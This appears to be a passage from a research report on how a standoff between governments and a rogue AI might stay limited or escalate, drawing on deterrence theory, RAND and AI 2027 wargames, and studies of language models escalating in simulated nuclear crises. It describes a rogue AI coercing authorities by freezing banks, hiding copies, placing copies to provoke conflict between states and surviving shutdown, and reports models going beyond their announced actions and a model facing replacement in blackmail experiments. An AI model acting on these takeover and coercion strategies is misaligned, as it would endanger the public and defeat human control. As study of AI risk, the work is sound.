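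Restraint doesn't always need a public boundary. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew this and said little, because they feared the public would demand a wider war. Each government could see what the other was doing, and the secrecy protected both from pressure at home. Officials in the standoff might similarly describe the first bank outage as a technical fault while they talked to the AI. An AI that wanted a deal would have reason to go along with this. But too many companies would probably know the truth for the secret to last long, and customers who believed the official story wouldn't prepare for the next outage.

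Cyberattacks between states are the closest existing parallel to what the AI would do, and they have rarely led to armed conflict. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them, most of it minor. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and American forces attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

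Part of the explanation may be that people regard computers as a separate category. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. One would expect this if "no physical force" were already a focal point. An AI that only froze accounts might benefit from the same reluctance to retaliate.

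This evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to the standoff. First, states choose cyber operations partly because they don't expect them to cause a war, so the record leaves out operations they thought too dangerous to try. Second, the states showed restraint by not responding with physical force. Authorities could observe that limit and still wage total war on an AI, because they can delete it with ordinary computer commands.

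### A ladder for sabotaging AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the escalation ladder to a conflict between states over AI. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the AI. The threat of sabotage should make each government hesitate to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their ladder has three named thresholds.

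| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages |
| *Covert sabotage threshold* | Stealing a model, or secretly making its training go wrong |
| *Overt sabotage threshold* | Openly hacking data centres or their power plants |
| *Kinetic threshold* | Physically attacking them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening things unrelated to AI |

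"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments explain this ladder to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities. That would remove one of the difficulties Goldstein raises, but only at sites where governments controlled construction, because a rogue AI could still rent computing space in a city such as London.

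Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the arguments for and against this scheme. One argument against it is that AI progress has no clear red line. A country could add computing power so gradually that no single addition seemed to justify an attack. Any limit that isn't all-or-nothing has this problem. In the scheme's favor, a rival that started with small cyberattacks would reveal what it objected to and leave time for talks before any missile strike. Delaney also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but not physical strikes on one another's civilian AI projects, so the threshold for physical strikes is probably the most solid part of the ladder. Overall, Delaney estimates a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI by at least six months.

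The lower steps transfer badly to a fight with the AI itself. A government can sabotage a rival's training run in secret because the rival has trouble telling sabotage from an ordinary fault, but a rogue AI watching its own copies might notice much sooner. The sabotaged country still has its cities, army and economy, and can decide that the project isn't worth a war. The computers under attack may be nearly everything an AI has, so a step that is moderate between states could threaten its existence.

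Escalation on one ladder could also cause escalation on the other. If the United States hacked a Chinese data centre to remove rogue copies, China might treat this as an attack on its own AI industry and retaliate. A still-limited conflict with an AI could then set off a larger one between governments. The AI would therefore have a reason to put copies where this was likely to happen.

### When one side acts in seconds

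Schelling thought that the speed of nuclear war, more than its destructiveness, made people give up on controlling it. If cities were being destroyed at one a week, or even one an hour, he argued, no leader would ignore the chance to stop before the rest were gone. Kahn's ladder also depends on people having time to decide at each rung whether to climb further. An AI might freeze a bank, see the authorities start to delete its copies, and attack a power company before the first official had finished reading the alert, which would leave people almost no time to make decisions on the middle rungs.

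Speed also causes mistakes, a point Goldstein takes from Schelling. Schelling worried that each side in a restrained nuclear war might have only a "brief and busy instant" to judge whether the restraint was still holding, and that twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact could ruin the chance to keep the war limited. A government would need to decide in advance who would speak to a rogue AI, and on whose authority.

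An AI that wants concessions has to act more slowly than it could. As Schelling wrote of bombing campaigns, coercion has to move at the pace of diplomacy, because the other side needs time to comply, for example by having a cabinet approve a transfer of servers. If the AI attacked a third bank before ministers had met to discuss the first, it would use up its threats without gaining anything. Speed would help it much more in a surprise attack meant to disable the authorities, so a long pause after each step would be mildly reassuring evidence that it still wanted a deal. If it were losing copies quickly, it would pause for less time, because waiting might leave it with nothing to threaten with.

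People could try to keep up by letting software respond for them, but automated systems can set off a cycle of reactions to one another. This happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs responded to each other's sales. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule broke the cycle by stopping trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, far too short a time for people to work out what was happening.

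A similar pause could be useful in the standoff, because banks and power stations also fail by accident. Suppose each day brings a 1% chance of an ordinary failure that looks like an attack. If the authorities' software escalates at once, the chance of at least one mistaken escalation in 60 days is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If it waits an hour while engineers check, and they recognise nine false alarms out of ten, the chance falls to about 6%. The drawback is that a real attack would go unanswered for that hour. A country whose hospitals and payment systems can run for a day on backups can tolerate the delay, but one without backups may feel it has to respond immediately.

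## How officials and AI models have behaved in simulated crises

Some American officials have rehearsed deciding whether a wave of failures is an attack by an AI, a decision no government has yet faced. Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries and let them fight. The exercises suggest what officials would want to know and do, and the games show how models handle threats. But hardly any of these simulations put people and an AI on opposite sides of a dispute they could settle.

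### Officials facing an AI that does not communicate

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues describe each run as a two-hour meeting in which the players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

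In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

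The players' preferred response in the first half depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before it can spread | Essential partner |

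The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also worried about further attacks, and the less they knew about what was coming, the more they favoured aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

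A tacit limit on attacking banks would depend on the authorities correctly identifying why a bank failed. That looks easier in the standoff, because the AI has written to them and made a demand. But if a third bank fails during a truce, they still have to work out whether the AI, a criminal gang or a faulty update is to blame.

In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the others running, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would have to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made them, some of which were foreign. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, in case the attacker had taken over the machines' software. In the second half, every group also wanted to attack the AI itself but didn't know how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using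 electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the report on the exercises, has examined separately. Officials who want a limited response but lack the tools for it may have to choose between doing very little and doing something drastic.

The AI in RAND's exercise never communicated, so players had to guess at its goals. They wanted to understand its motives and psychology so that they could talk to it, which is mild evidence against Goldstein's worry that decision-makers would see AIs as tools that nobody needs to bargain with. But people may also want to understand an enemy in order to defeat it. And the AI made no demands that players could have met to end the conflict, so their wish to attack it is a poor guide to how they would have answered an offer.

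RAND wrote the second half in advance, so the players' decisions in the first half couldn't change it. The exercise therefore can't show whether the AI would have held back if the players had. Smith and colleagues also report themes from observers' notes and don't count how many players favoured each response.

Two of the groups discussed what the public might do. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. Even if a government kept to a limit, such as storing the AI's copies instead of deleting them, angry citizens might break that limit.

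### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

*AI 2027* is a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems help improve themselves and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The project also runs the forecast as a game. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, who took roles such as the US president. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice gave it values that weren't evil but put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

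The AI safety researcher David Krueger played in another session, in Washington, with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. Securing everything took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find some way to regain power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people, so they considered the game lost.

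The delay mattered because the AI needed only one refuge and could keep looking for one while some sites were still running. A few months is also about one round of the game, and the AI would normally become more capable in that time. The players had also made their own search harder by unplugging every other AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one.

However, the players predicted the defeat rather than playing it out. As Adler points out, a person playing a superintelligence can't think of everything a real one would, so the group has to decide how much such an AI could achieve from a few computers. AI Impacts and Yudkowsky disagree about much the same thing. Someone who thought the AI would need large data centres and a supply of new chips might have called the same final position a human victory.

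Other versions of the scenario end differently. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts one ending of the original forecast in which the leading developer discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. In one session of the game, a competent and worried US government led an international pause and the humans won easily, but when China had that role, the AIs won easily. These sessions suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who stops AI development and how early, but they are few, and each reflects its players' beliefs about AI. They are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as a shutdown that takes months, than for estimating the odds of success.

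### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied how models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

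At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats. In the paper, 95% is both the share of games with tactical use and the share in which both sides made nuclear threats or preparations.)

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it went as far as threatening strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
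|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

The accidents came from a rule of the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action, and the rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game, so it would be wrong to conclude that full-scale war happened only by accident. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing it too, but the main text explains that it didn't.)

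The models never chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, including the smallest, which was merely symbolic. Their most accommodating choice was to return to their starting positions, which they did in about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked, with opponents reducing their level of force only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. They did so even less often after actual nuclear use, though Payne gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

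The models observed some limits. Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them, and GPT-5.2 confined its largest intended strikes to military targets, much as McNamara had proposed. But the models' firmest limit was all-out war, whereas states since 1945 have stopped short of any nuclear use. An AI might therefore understand thresholds in Schelling's sense and still set them far beyond what people would consider a limited conflict.

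At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but failed to adapt. The authorities in the standoff could make the same mistake by trusting the AI's announcements after a small trial exchange.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover. This fits the earlier argument that an AI about to lose everything will take risks it would otherwise avoid. But the games with deadlines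 also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The deadlines also ended the game, whereas the authorities and the AI could agree to extend a Friday ultimatum.

### How far the rules explain the results

In Payne's scoring, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting would therefore lose territory. The rules also rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. Until one side had used them, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a threat against military forces, so a model gained no territory by answering the second with the first, but it could gain some by using a weapon.

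The models also couldn't end a game by agreement. A game ended when one side won enough territory or surrendered, when both chose all-out war, or when time ran out. Fighting wore down the two armies but didn't shrink the territory they were fighting over. In terms of the bargaining model, *d* was roughly zero, so there was almost no range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Payne's games don't test the view that a conflict with an AI would stay limited, because that view depends on such a range.

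Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear war. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, it had been told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without such a prompt.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that accidents could make an action only more extreme, never less. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games. Both of the accidental all-out wars ended their games at once, so neither side had a chance to respond to the mistake. The critique also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure because the average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear use,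 the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.9^31 = 0.96, or 96%.

The lower figure better describes a typical decision by the models, though small risks would add up over a long conflict.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That matters less here, since half of the question is how an AI would behave. The more serious problem is that Payne had the models play two national leaders instead of themselves. One leader was described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and nothing in the game threatened the models' own copies or goals. The blackmail experiments came closer to posing such a threat, because the model in those stories was itself due to be replaced.

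Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on how to accept a defeat or stop a war that has already turned nuclear. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If this explanation is right, a rogue AI might have learned to escalate in the same way, but developers could change this by training models on better examples.

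A small experiment suggests the escalation comes from the models' instructions instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The countries avoided war, even when one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that country was then told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. The researchers ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, so they don't know which difference between the two studies mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

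If goals are the main cause, much would depend on whether a misaligned AI's goal was something it could share, such as computing power, or something it couldn't, such as being the only AI in the world. League and Dawson also noticed that in a set of Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. A model that appears to be making a decision may be repeating famous history, which is a reason for caution with any game that resembles the Cold War.

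### Earlier and later tests

Researchers had found models escalating before Payne did. In January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. A summary for policymakers by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also cited a 2021 study in which heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with models playing the same US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

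*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the later studies, uses single questions instead of whole games. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios, with the country and the wording varied. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. The models gave the same answer five times out of five to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

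This also matters for the human side, because the authorities might ask an AI model for advice during a standoff. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but that models already help to shape strategists' discussions. A minister who asked a model twice whether to threaten a national blackout might get two different answers.

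Fixed lists of answers may hide a model's willingness to compromise. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" to a few questions about arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's models had no such option. The benchmark doesn't show whether the models would keep to those conditions, since each scenario ends with the answer.

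Wording also changes the results. Jensen and colleagues found that three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a possible nuclear strike. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, though "escalation" there included milder steps such as economic pressure. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Results this sensitive to wording can show that a model is capable of escalating, but not how likely a rogue AI is to do so.

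### People playing against an AI

A few wargames put people and AI models on opposite sides. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes one from November 2025, in which NATO defence attachés played against a state run by an AI in an imagined Arctic crisis. The institute, at George Mason University, was testing whether an ordinary commercial model could act convincingly as a state, and wasn't evaluating the attachés' decisions. Researchers could adapt the method to the standoff by having officials play against a model in the role of an AI that is losing copies of itself, and giving both sides the option of an agreement.

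An earlier game may indicate how people would respond to an AI that held back. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), American players acting as China faced two versions of the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan, one made up of people and one run by AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the China team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. The team backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight. The institute thinks the difference in signals influenced the team's decision, but accepts that other factors may have contributed, such as having Americans play China.

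Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games, where its restraint encouraged its opponents to press harder. If an AI froze one bank and spared the rest, officials might likewise mistake its restraint for the limit of its abilities and speed up the deletions.
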